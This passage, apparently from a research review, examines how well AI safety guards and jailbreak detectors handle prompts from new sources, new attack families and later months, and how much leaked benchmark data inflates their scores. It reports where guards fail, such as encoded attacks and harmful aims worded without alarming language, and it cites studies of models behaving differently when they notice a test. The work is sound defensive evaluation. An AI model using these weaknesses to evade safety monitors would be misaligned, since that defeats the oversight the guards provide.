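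The gap was 8.4 points for Llama (on a scale where an AUC of 1 is 100 points), 8.0 for the larger Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. All four had an AUC of at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so their cross-validation scores did not indicate which would do worst on a new source.

The average hides large differences between datasets. On the password attempts, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the official test split to 79.4% when the whole dataset was left out. On the SafeGuard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples of the same dataset, so the differences are approximate. The probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out, although both consist of harmful requests. For one set of injections aimed at AI agents, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama and zero with the smallest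 Qwen. Someone using a guard on a new source of prompts would learn more from this range than from the average.

Part of the gap may arise because the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 need not mean the same thing for each of them. The best cut-off between harmful and harmless varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. The result still matters, because a company that deploys a guard also has to fix its cut-off before it sees the new prompts.

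### How classifiers recognise a dataset

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising the source of a prompt from any of those eleven is enough to label it correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal activity as the main probes, and 96.6% of the time using a version of that activity broken down into simpler features, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

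To look for direct evidence that the classifier actually uses the source, Fomin took the 50 features with the most influence on the verdict and checked how much each one's influence shrank when a dataset was left out of training. For 14 of them (28%), it shrank by at least half, which suggests that they were proxies for particular datasets. But this share depends heavily on the cut-off, and other reasonable choices give anything from 14% to 56%. Removing the 14 features also changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

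On five datasets with a real mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower with the dataset left out than in cross-validation. A builder therefore can't eliminate the gap just by avoiding single-class datasets.

Fomin then tried seven standard repairs:

- Training the classifier against a second one that tries to guess the dataset raised the held-out result by 0.4 points, with large swings on individual datasets.
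- Giving small datasets more weight lowered it by 1.0 or 0.5 points, depending on the formula.
- Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points.
- Balancing harmful and harmless prompts changed it by 0.1 points at most.
- Deleting the parts of the internal activity that best identify the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.
- Deleting the shortcut features in Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.

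None of these comes close to making up the difference, although Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. The most informative failure was deleting the activity that identifies a dataset. Deleting the same amount of activity at random did almost no damage, so some of what identifies a dataset must also help to identify harm. For example, a collection of password attempts is recognisable partly by its focus on passwords, which is also what makes it malicious. A method that removes dataset-identifying information will therefore lose some of the information needed to identify harm.

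Holding out a dataset is a weaker test when it overlaps with the training datasets. As the JailbreakBench example showed, a new collection may borrow almost half its harmful requests from older ones. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset, and all of these prompts were harmless. When one copy is in the held-out dataset, the other stays in training, so the results on harmless prompts are probably a little too good. Prompts written from scratch for the test avoid this problem, and the next section covers how guards perform on them.

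### IBM's comparison of guardrails

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences, from simple filters to large language models, on prompts from many sources. The IBM team trained four of these defences, all classifiers, on 18 datasets and held out nine other datasets for an out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

The simplest of the four is a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which uses only the individual words and punctuation marks in a prompt. On new prompts from the training sources it did surprisingly well, with an AUC of 0.99, and 99.5% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. It caught 61.8% of the attacks from those sources and 39.6% of the attacks from the OOD sources. Some of the drop must come from vocabulary, because a classifier that relies on individual words has little evidence to use when an attacker chooses different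 ones.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. The random forest's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9% on the OOD test, even though it missed more attacks. Attacks made up about 16% of the first test but only 3.5% of the OOD test, so a guard that let every prompt through would have been 96.5% accurate on the OOD test.

BERT, a small language model that the team also trained, shows a similar problem with a different measure. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are really malicious, fell from 97% on the first test to 47.1% on the OOD test. More than half of that drop comes from the different mixture of prompts, because attacks were much rarer in the OOD test, and precision falls when attacks are rare even if the guard is no worse. BERT also got worse. The published figures imply that its false alarm rate rose from about 0.5% to about 3.1%, and that the share of attacks it caught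 fell from 91.7% to 74.7%. With the first test's mixture of prompts, those OOD error rates would have given a precision of about 82%.

The OOD test also has only 376 malicious prompts, compared with 10,327 benign ones, so the random forest's 39.6% has a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 45%, even if the prompts are independent.

Zizzo and colleagues were struck by how well small trained classifiers performed compared with much larger guards, and they offer two explanations. The public datasets may represent real attacks well enough that a small classifier is enough, or large guards may generalise better but the public datasets are too narrow to show it. Fomin's results favour the second explanation, because performance varied so much depending on which dataset was omitted.

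The comparison with the other guards also needs care because the nine datasets were held out only from the classifiers that IBM trained. Nobody outside the companies concerned knows which of these datasets the ready-made guards had been trained on. A guard from the security firm Protect AI caught 21.7% of the attacks in the supposedly familiar set and 55.1% in the OOD set. The labels would predict the opposite, but they did not apply to that guard. In Akhi's test, Protect AI's guard also caught all 300 encoded attacks withheld from the new classifier, probably because the guard's training data already covered that kind of attack. Anyone who publishes a split therefore needs to state which systems the data was held out from.

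### Attack families

Akhi's main test withheld three kinds of attack from training: encoded text, instructions broken into pieces, and attacks in other languages. The classifier that had scored 100% on random prompts scored 75.5% here. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. It caught every attack in two familiar categories, even with new documents and wording, so the main difficulty was the unfamiliar kind of attack.

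When Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and broken-up attacks to the training data, the score on a subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more training data of the old kinds nor a larger model had a comparable effect. A developer who has spotted a new attack may therefore need only a few examples to improve a model's defenses against it. But the 24 prompts were less than 0.6% of the training set, so a developer could easily overlook that many and report a strong result on an attack family that was not held out.

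Evaluators can also hold out a new variant of a familiar attack, a useful middle option between the familiar attack itself and a new family. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how quickly a developer can block an attack after seeing a few examples. The researchers showed the defence one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers trained a guard on them. They tested the guard on the same strategies with new requests, and on a variant of each strategy that it had not seen, such as an encoding attack that switches to another code.

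Averaged over three target models, the trained guard cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on the familiar versions and by 93.6% on the variants. The share of the original success rate that remained was therefore 16 times larger on the variants (6.4% versus 0.4%). Filters that search for fixed text patterns did well on the familiar attacks after a single example, but they lost much more of their advantage on the variants than the trained guard did.

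Peng and colleagues label the variants OOD, which is fair as long as readers remember that the defence had already seen an example of all six strategies. The result therefore supports a claim about attackers who adapt a known jailbreak, but not about attackers who use a strategy outside those six.

A held-out attack family can also closely resemble the families that were not held out. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a guard against attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and the guard still caught 99.98% of the omitted attacks on average, with no false alarms. The guard may be that good, but all four families have the same goal and may produce similar prompts. The researchers also split the harmless prompts at random, so the guard could have learned what those look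 like and flagged everything else.

Fomin's data give some idea of when holding out a whole category matters. With AdvBench and HarmBench left out one at a time, the probes caught 71.1% of harmful requests in the report's summary of that category. With both left out together, they caught 44.6%, since they could no longer train on one dataset before being tested on the other. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset at a time lowered the score by only about a point. A wider gap between training and test data usually makes a test harder, but accuracy on one set of injected emails rose by 9.9 points when the whole category was left out.

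Whether a held-out set is out of distribution (OOD) can also depend on which part of the system is tested. In January 2025 Anthropic tested two guards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one that screened prompts and one that screened answers, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with methods missing from the training data. Surprisingly, the answer guard did better on these than on the ordinary test. The most likely reason is that the new methods changed the prompts, which this guard does not screen, while the answers could still resemble those in its training data. The set would then be OOD only for the prompt guard. Anthropic also suspected that some of the new attacks made Claude's answers worse, and so easier to recognise as suspicious.

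### Later months

All the splits so far depend on the tester's idea of what a new prompt looks like. A split by time avoids this in principle, because the tester trains on everything up to a set date and tests on whatever people tried afterwards.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later.

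They then tried retraining the detector every week. Each week's version labelled the prompts that arrived in the following week, and only after that did those prompts join the training data. The test therefore stayed ahead of the training throughout. The researchers set the cut-off so that the detector flagged 0.1% of benign prompts, and compared three versions over the whole period:

| Detector | Share of jailbreaks caught |
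|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with correct human labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.7% |

The last row is the surprising one because it required no human labels after the first month. The researchers explain that jailbreaks changed slowly enough from week to week for the detector to label nearly all the new ones correctly.

A detector that retrains on its own labels needs to start out fairly accurate, because it also learns from its mistakes. When the researchers labelled only one week of data at the beginning and allowed 1% false alarms, this detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that never retrained. A detector retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%.

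These results come only from handwritten, single-message jailbreaks from 2023. About 3,000 of the 3,900 are partly simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks, drew ten prompts for each day, and attached a different harmful request to each. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes and half favoured those gaining votes quickly. This sampling method is a sensible guess at how people choose jailbreaks, but the measured drift depends on it.

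With this sampling, each template also appears about 40 times on average, and a popular template from the spring can still appear in December. The 5.5% miss rate is therefore an average over old and new jailbreaks, and the rate on new ones alone was presumably higher. The average is the right number for a company that wants to predict next month's traffic, since real users repeat old jailbreaks too. It is less useful for judging what will happen when someone invents a new attack.

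Piet and colleagues also tested their detector on two families of computer-generated attacks that do not appear in their dataset. Among the attacks that drew harmful answers, the regularly retrained detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other. The same approach had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the split by time, so the new families were a far harder test than ten months of gradual change.

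A second method did better on the new families, catching 51% and 79%. It adds the suspicious part of a prompt to other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers them, so it depends more on what an attack does than on how it looks. It did worse than the retrained detector on the ordinary jailbreaks, so a tester who had split the data only by time would have had little reason to keep it.

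### Harmless prompts from new sources

Harmless datasets need to be held out as well as attacks. In Fomin's test, the probes wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails, all of them harmless, when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4% when none were. A company might accept the first false alarm rate, but the second is more than one email in six.

A tester who holds out attack families but splits the harmless prompts at random will not see this. The rapid response study has a mild version of the problem. The harmless prompts in both its training and test data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate of their best guard may partly reflect its adjustment to WildChat.

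Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using ordinary traffic from one Google product. They chose the cut-off and ran the final test on traffic from a different product, with prompts unrelated to coding for the cut-off and only coding prompts for the test.

They also tested the probes on very long prompts, although most of the probes had been trained only on short ones. One probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts, which would make it useless. Another flagged no harmless long prompts but missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

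The choice of harmless prompts also makes a big difference. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as the guard, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The first figure indicates how often most users would see a false alarm, and the second how often a security engineer would. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise uses two sets of injection prompts from sources outside its training data, only one of which includes harmless prompts worded like attacks.

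Some out-of-distribution tests contain too few harmless prompts to measure a low false alarm rate. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) holds out five whole datasets, but 97% of the resulting 3,296 test prompts are jailbreaks and only about 100 are harmless. A guard that flagged every prompt would be 97% accurate on this test.

Some guards flag most prompts, harmless or not. A public detector from the company deepset caught every attack in Akhi's test but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. Fomin tested a deepset detector on entirely different data, where it caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

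Most guards produce a score, so the tester can trade missed attacks against false alarms by moving the cut-off. Comparing two guards at different false alarm rates can give the wrong ranking. With a cut-off of 0.5, Fomin's probes caught 71.2% of jailbreaks from datasets left out of their training, compared with 48.5% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2. But the probes flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, and Prompt Guard flagged only 0.4%. When Fomin moved the cut-off so that the probes also flagged 0.4%, they caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks. This comparison may still be unfair to the probes, because Prompt Guard could have trained on some of those datasets.

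The tester also has to choose the cut-off without using the test data. *Beyond AUROC* removed any prompts that appeared in both the data used to set the cut-off and the final evaluation data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter approach from another project, the Gate AI evaluation, which fixes one cut-off at a low false alarm rate and then checks whether it still works on each held-out dataset.

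The rarer attacks are, the lower the false alarm rate should be. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in a thousand is a jailbreak. At the rates in the JailbreaksOverTime study, a weekly retrained detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 998 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and flag 9,990 harmless prompts, so about ten in eleven of its alarms would be wrong. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, it would miss one more jailbreak but flag only 999 harmless prompts, about 9,000 fewer.

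To show that a guard meets such a standard, with the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,800 harmless prompts and no false alarms. The tester needs more if the prompts come in batches from the same source, but harmless prompts are much easier to collect than new jailbreaks.

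## How much scores fall on new prompts, and why

Guard models can do much worse on prompts written from scratch than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available guards from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. About 1,300 of the test prompts came from public collections, which included plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, jailbreaks posted online in 2022 and 2023, and ordinary chatbot conversations. Young's team wrote the other 145 for the study, often setting a request in a professional context such as academic research or a company's security review.

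Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they handle new prompts.

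### Counting only the harmful prompts

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of 31.6 points, even though it had learned nothing about any of the prompts.

The published results are detailed enough to separate out the harmful prompts. The rows of the dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, because they list 610 harmless prompts while the stated total implies 510. The figure of 510 is probably right, since it reproduces the overall accuracy that Young reports for each guard. That leaves 800 harmful prompts in the public set and 135 in the new one.

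Qwen3Guard caught about 767 of these 935 harmful prompts and classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If those 49 include all ten harmless prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 new harmful prompts (29%) and 728 of the 800 public ones (91%). If they include none of the ten, it caught 49 (36%) and 718 (90%). The same calculation gives a narrow range for each of the other guards:

| Guard | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
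|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

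Young's list of falls omits the tenth guard, a community version of LlamaGuard that caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.

Qwen3Guard's score still falls by at least 53 points, so the mix of prompts explains very little of its fall. WildGuard still loses at least 39 points, and the larger Granite guard at least 31. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported fall of 26.2 points disappears, because the model caught about a fifth of harmful prompts from either source. Most of ShieldGemma-9B's fall disappears too.

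The small Granite guard caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, but it classified only 65.7% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91.2% for Qwen3Guard. LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest fall, classified 64.1% of them correctly. A guard that flagged prompts at random would have no fall at all, so a small gap between old and new prompts is not a good reason to choose a guard.

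Some of Granite's errors may come from answering prompts instead of classifying them, which Young found it did in 11.1% of cases. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6%. This is a serious fault in a guard, but it is different from failing to recognise a new attack.

Chance cannot explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The 95% Wilson interval for 49 correct answers out of 145 runs from about 27% to 42%, far below 91%. But Granite's 6.5-point fall is within the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the new set. These intervals apply only to this kind of prompt. Young's team chose attack styles they expected to work, so another team's 145 prompts might have produced a much smaller fall, or a larger one.

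### New prompts of a different kind

The new prompts differ from the public ones in more than their age. The guards' average error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of plain requests in JailbreakBench. It was 54.8% and 56.9% for the two public collections of jailbreaks, 76.6% for new prompts presented as research, and 96.8% for new prompts presented as company business.

The public jailbreaks were about as easy to find online as the JailbreakBench requests, yet the guards misclassified them at least twice as often in nearly every comparison. Public availability alone therefore can't explain the error rates. A plain request for something harmful is easier to recognise than one with an elaborate setting, whether or not a guard has seen it.

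Some of the new prompts are also arguably harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another comes from a customer who wants a late refund because of a death in the family. A guard could reasonably allow both, but they belong to categories in which Young's results count an allowed prompt as an error. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but they could still define harm more broadly than the guards' developers do.

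Young also tested five of the guards with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point, which Young takes as evidence that it understands meaning. However, the prompts to be classified stayed the same, so a guard that had memorised them could be just as steady. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so a low score can also come from how a tester sets up the guard.

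### A score that fell from 1 to 0

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even more dramatic fall. GuardNet is a small guard for prompt injections and jailbreaks, built at a Brazilian company, and the researchers compared it with several existing detectors. They used F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malicious prompts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

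A detector from Protect AI scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the project, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the 50 prompts may reproduce publicly known attacks. They conclude that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not generalise to newer ones.

But the 200 JailbreakBench prompts contain no attacks. Half are plain harmful requests and half are harmless requests on similar topics, whereas the original 50 prompts included prompt injections and jailbreaks. If Protect AI built its detector to find attempts to override instructions or evade safeguards, it should have flagged none of the 200. It flagged none of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones, which fits this explanation, though the paper does not specify what the detector was meant to catch.

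The other detectors' results also support this explanation. Two general-purpose language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest on JailbreakBench (0.828 and 0.807), and both can recognise a harmful topic without any sign of an attack. GuardNet's development also showed that recognising attacks is different from recognising harmful content. F1 stayed near 0.65 on one training source of harmful content but reached about 0.95 on other sources.

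It is also doubtful that the JailbreakBench requests were new to the detectors. The benchmark has been public since 2024 and borrows heavily from older ones. Young included the same benchmark, which this study treats as unseen, in the familiar set.

Neves and colleagues describe their JailbreakBench figures as the best F1 at any cut-off, but the F1 of 0.000 can't be the best possible result. On an evenly balanced set, a cut-off low enough to flag every prompt would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 probably comes from a fixed cut-off. The detector's AUC was 0.600, slightly better than guessing.

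GuardNet's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, only a little above the score for flagging every request. It caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. This is a weakness for anyone who wants a guard against harmful requests, but the comparison shows little about how GuardNet would handle new jailbreaks.

### Repeated requests and alarming words

Public prompts can also be easy because they vary so little. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) converted each of the 520 requests in AdvBench into a vector representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Over 45% of the requests had at least one near-copy with a similarity of 0.95 or more, and over 11% had one at 0.99.

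At a similarity of 0.85, about 11% of the AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdvBench, because short commands that open with the same few words will look more alike than stories about different people buying different things. HarmBench had much less repetition than AdvBench, with 16% of its requests duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a maths sample of the same size.

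When the researchers kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a cut-off of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. The near-copies make scores less precise even for a model that has never seen AdvBench. If the model treats all the requests in a group alike, the test is only as precise as one with 207 items, and its confidence intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives. A model that has trained on AdvBench may also learn from one leaked request to refuse several others.

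Golchin and Wetter also found that refusals depended heavily on openly alarming language. When they reworded AdvBench requests without it, the average attack success rate (ASR) across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. They take this as evidence that public tests make models look safer than they are. The rewording changed more than individual words, so the whole rise can't be attributed to vocabulary. A second limitation is that the same language model reworded the requests and judged the answers. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it matters because people with harmful aims often have good reason to hide them.

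Ordinary paraphrasing has a much smaller effect on some guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents on requests altered by typing errors, four styles of machine rewriting or a human paraphrase. These changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo change did. Translation had a larger effect. But *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which studied guards that judge a model's answers, shows that even a minor paraphrase can flip a verdict between safe and unsafe.

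These results are easier to reconcile if "wording" covers both a prompt's exact phrasing and how openly it states its aim. A paraphrase usually leaves a harmful aim as obvious as before, so a guard that detects alarming ideas will still catch it. The same guard can miss a harmful aim that is stated less openly.

### Removing the leaked prompts

If memorised prompts were the main reason for high scores, removing them from a test should lower the score noticeably. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tried this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* with a small guard they had built for Russian and English. They could search the guard's training data directly, which most outsiders cannot do. It overlapped with 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test, 21.3% of the prompts in the safety test Aegis-2.0, and 10.0% of the attack prompts in another test, S-Eval.

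On S-Eval, removing the contaminated prompts lowered recall only from 0.806 to 0.784. The overlap was all in one attack category, which the researchers removed entirely. The guard had caught 99.6% of the prompts in that category, 21 points more than on the rest of the test. The overall score hardly moved because only a tenth of the test had leaked. By the mixture formula for leaked and unleaked prompts, 0.1 × 0.996 + 0.9 × 0.784 is about 0.805. The small drop is therefore not good evidence that leakage hardly matters. Either leakage raised recall a great deal in that category or the category was easy to begin with, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

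Aegis-2.0 provides a cleaner test because Oblakov and colleagues could remove its 199 exact copies of training examples, about a tenth of the prompts, without dropping a whole category. F1 barely changed, going from 0.8229 to 0.8230, which suggests that the guard did no better on the copies than on the other prompts. If it had classified all the copies correctly and 80% of the rest, removing the copies would have lowered its accuracy from 82% to 80%. Perhaps a few hundred copies among 464,092 training examples were too few for the guard to memorise. Removing every prompt that shared at least half of its word sequences with the training data lowered F1 slightly, to 0.809.

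The Russian prompt-injection test doesn't help decide the matter. The guard missed only 4 of its 4,417 attacks, so there was almost no room for the leaked prompts to score higher than the others. Oblakov and colleagues therefore warn against treating its recall of 0.999 as an independent result. Their search compared texts only within one language, and it found almost no overlap with the English version of the test, even though that version is a translation of the same attacks.

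Removing copies still leaves a test full of prompts from familiar sources, and results can be very different on a new source. In the same study, the researchers reserved 156 Russian dialogues and used them once, after the guard was final. The guard caught 91% of the attack prompts but wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% of the safe replies in the two sets used during development. Most likely, the new replies were unfamiliar to the guard because they continued role-play scenes but contained nothing harmful.

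For this guard, copied prompts made little difference, but performance changed a lot on a new kind of text. This agrees with Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results, in which the gap did not depend on the classifier having seen the test prompts. But the audit covers only one guard and doesn't rule out memorisation in Qwen3Guard or any other model whose training data remain secret.

### Four explanations of a fall

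People who build held-out tests worry most that a system has memorised prompts. It has learned to refuse or flag particular requests, and loses that advantage when the requests change. Qwen3Guard's results are consistent with this, because it did extremely well on public jailbreaks that most other guards did poorly on. But they are also consistent with it having trained on many similar jailbreaks and none in a professional setting.

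A system that relies on surface wording can show the same fall in scores even if no prompts leaked. It might learn from private training data that certain words usually indicate harm. It would then do well on AdvBench, where those words are common, and badly on requests that avoid them. A secret test would still overestimate the system's robustness if its prompts used the same blunt style as the public sets.

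The new prompts may also just be harder. In *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, Wedd compared about 60 plain requests from AdvBench with 60 newly written scenarios, mostly about robots, that used more complicated attacks. Qwen3-8B's ASR was 15.3% on AdvBench and 98.3% on the new scenarios, a gap of 83 points. Nemotron-30B's gap was 33 points. Wedd treats those 33 points as the effect of harder prompts and attributes the other 50 points of Qwen3-8B's gap to contamination.

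The subtraction works only if harder prompts would raise every model's ASR by the same amount, but a model with weaker safety training could easily be more vulnerable to complicated attacks. Nemotron may also have been trained on AdvBench. Wedd graded the answers by searching for refusal phrases, which counted a large model's empty answers as successful attacks and put its ASR at 46.4% instead of 7.1%. Wedd acknowledges that a fully controlled experiment would need new prompts in AdvBench's direct style. Without them, the 83 points are weak evidence of contamination.

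Finally, the definition of harm may have changed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark with the scoring methods of several other benchmarks. The unsafe rate was 0.974 with ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, about 0.45 with StrongREJECT's and about 0.12 with JailbreakBench's. If a tester switches to new prompts and a new scorer at once, a change of this size could hide any effect of the prompts. Guards need no judge, but the labels on the prompts can cause the same problem, as with the refund request in Young's set.

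A model might also behave better because it recognises that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) took prompts in English and five Indian languages and added a cue signalling a safety evaluation. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. But recognising a test does not always make a model more cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to a model's belief that a prompt tests its capabilities.

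In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it was being tested. The model then almost stopped writing such remarks and refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of these remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from a direct effect of the same neurons on refusal. A link between noticing a test and refusing therefore does not prove that noticing causes the refusal.

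These studies provide only indirect evidence about score drops on new jailbreaks. Recognising a test would cause a drop only if the new prompts looked less like a test than the old ones did, and a model can recognise a private test too. Test recognition is also unlikely to explain Young's results, because classifying prompts is what a guard model ordinarily does.

### Writing new prompts to the old recipe

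The way to separate these explanations is to write new prompts that match the old ones in everything except having been public. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of maths problems. Their new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems. They built and checked it as follows:

1. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and wrote new ones that needed the same number.
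2. Other people checked the problems and solved them independently. Of the 2,108 original problems, 1,375 passed.
3. The researchers discarded some of these so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.
4. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
5. They gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder.
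6. They tested two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, so neither could have learned from it. Both did about equally well on the two sets.

Given these checks, a model that scores lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably benefited from GSM8K being public. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k, while the most advanced models showed little or no fall. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger falls, which supports memorisation as part of the cause. These falls are far smaller than the 57 points reported for Qwen3Guard. Maths and safety differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small falls on GSM1k are a good reason not to assume that leakage explains most of a large gap.

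Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, applied the same idea to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They required the new and public questions to be similar in meaning by a numerical measure, and equally difficult for models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA's release. A trained classifier and human readers each also had to fail to tell the two sets apart. Some of the twenty models then tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones.

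Two sets can pass such checks and still differ in difficulty. For one of the models used to compare difficulty, the measured difference was −3.3 points with an uncertainty of 8.0, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. Those models were also much weaker than the ones under test, and questions that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one.

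A jailbreak version would start with new seed prompts that match the old ones in harm category, length and directness. Testers would then rework both sets with the same attacks and have the same judge score the answers without knowing which set they came from. A few further comparisons would isolate the other explanations:

| Comparison | What changes | What a worse result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
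| Old prompts with matched new ones | Whether the prompts were public | The system benefited from exposure to the old prompts |
| Old prompts with paraphrases that are just as direct | The exact wording | The system had memorised phrases |
| New prompts in blunt language with the same requests in neutral language | The vocabulary | The system relies on alarming words |
| New plain requests with the same requests inside an attack | The attack | The attack makes the prompts harder |
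| One set of answers scored by two judges | The definition of harm | The judges disagree about what counts as harmful |

Checking that two sets of prompts are equally difficult is harder for jailbreaks than for maths. A language model from before AdvBench may have had little safety training, and if it complies with nearly every request in both sets, a tester can't tell from its results whether the sets are equally difficult to refuse. For guards, a tester could instead train a small classifier on data that exclude both sets and check whether it does equally well on each. For chatbots, human ratings of how harmful and how obvious each request is would help, although the prompts that are difficult for people may differ from those that are difficult for models.

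Many safety tests also use prompts that were selected by running them on particular models. A matched set of new prompts would have to pass the same filter on the same models, because unfiltered prompts would probably be easier. Haimes and colleagues had to leave out many TruthfulQA questions because the benchmark's creators had filtered them with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available. MLCommons selected its prompts in a similar way.

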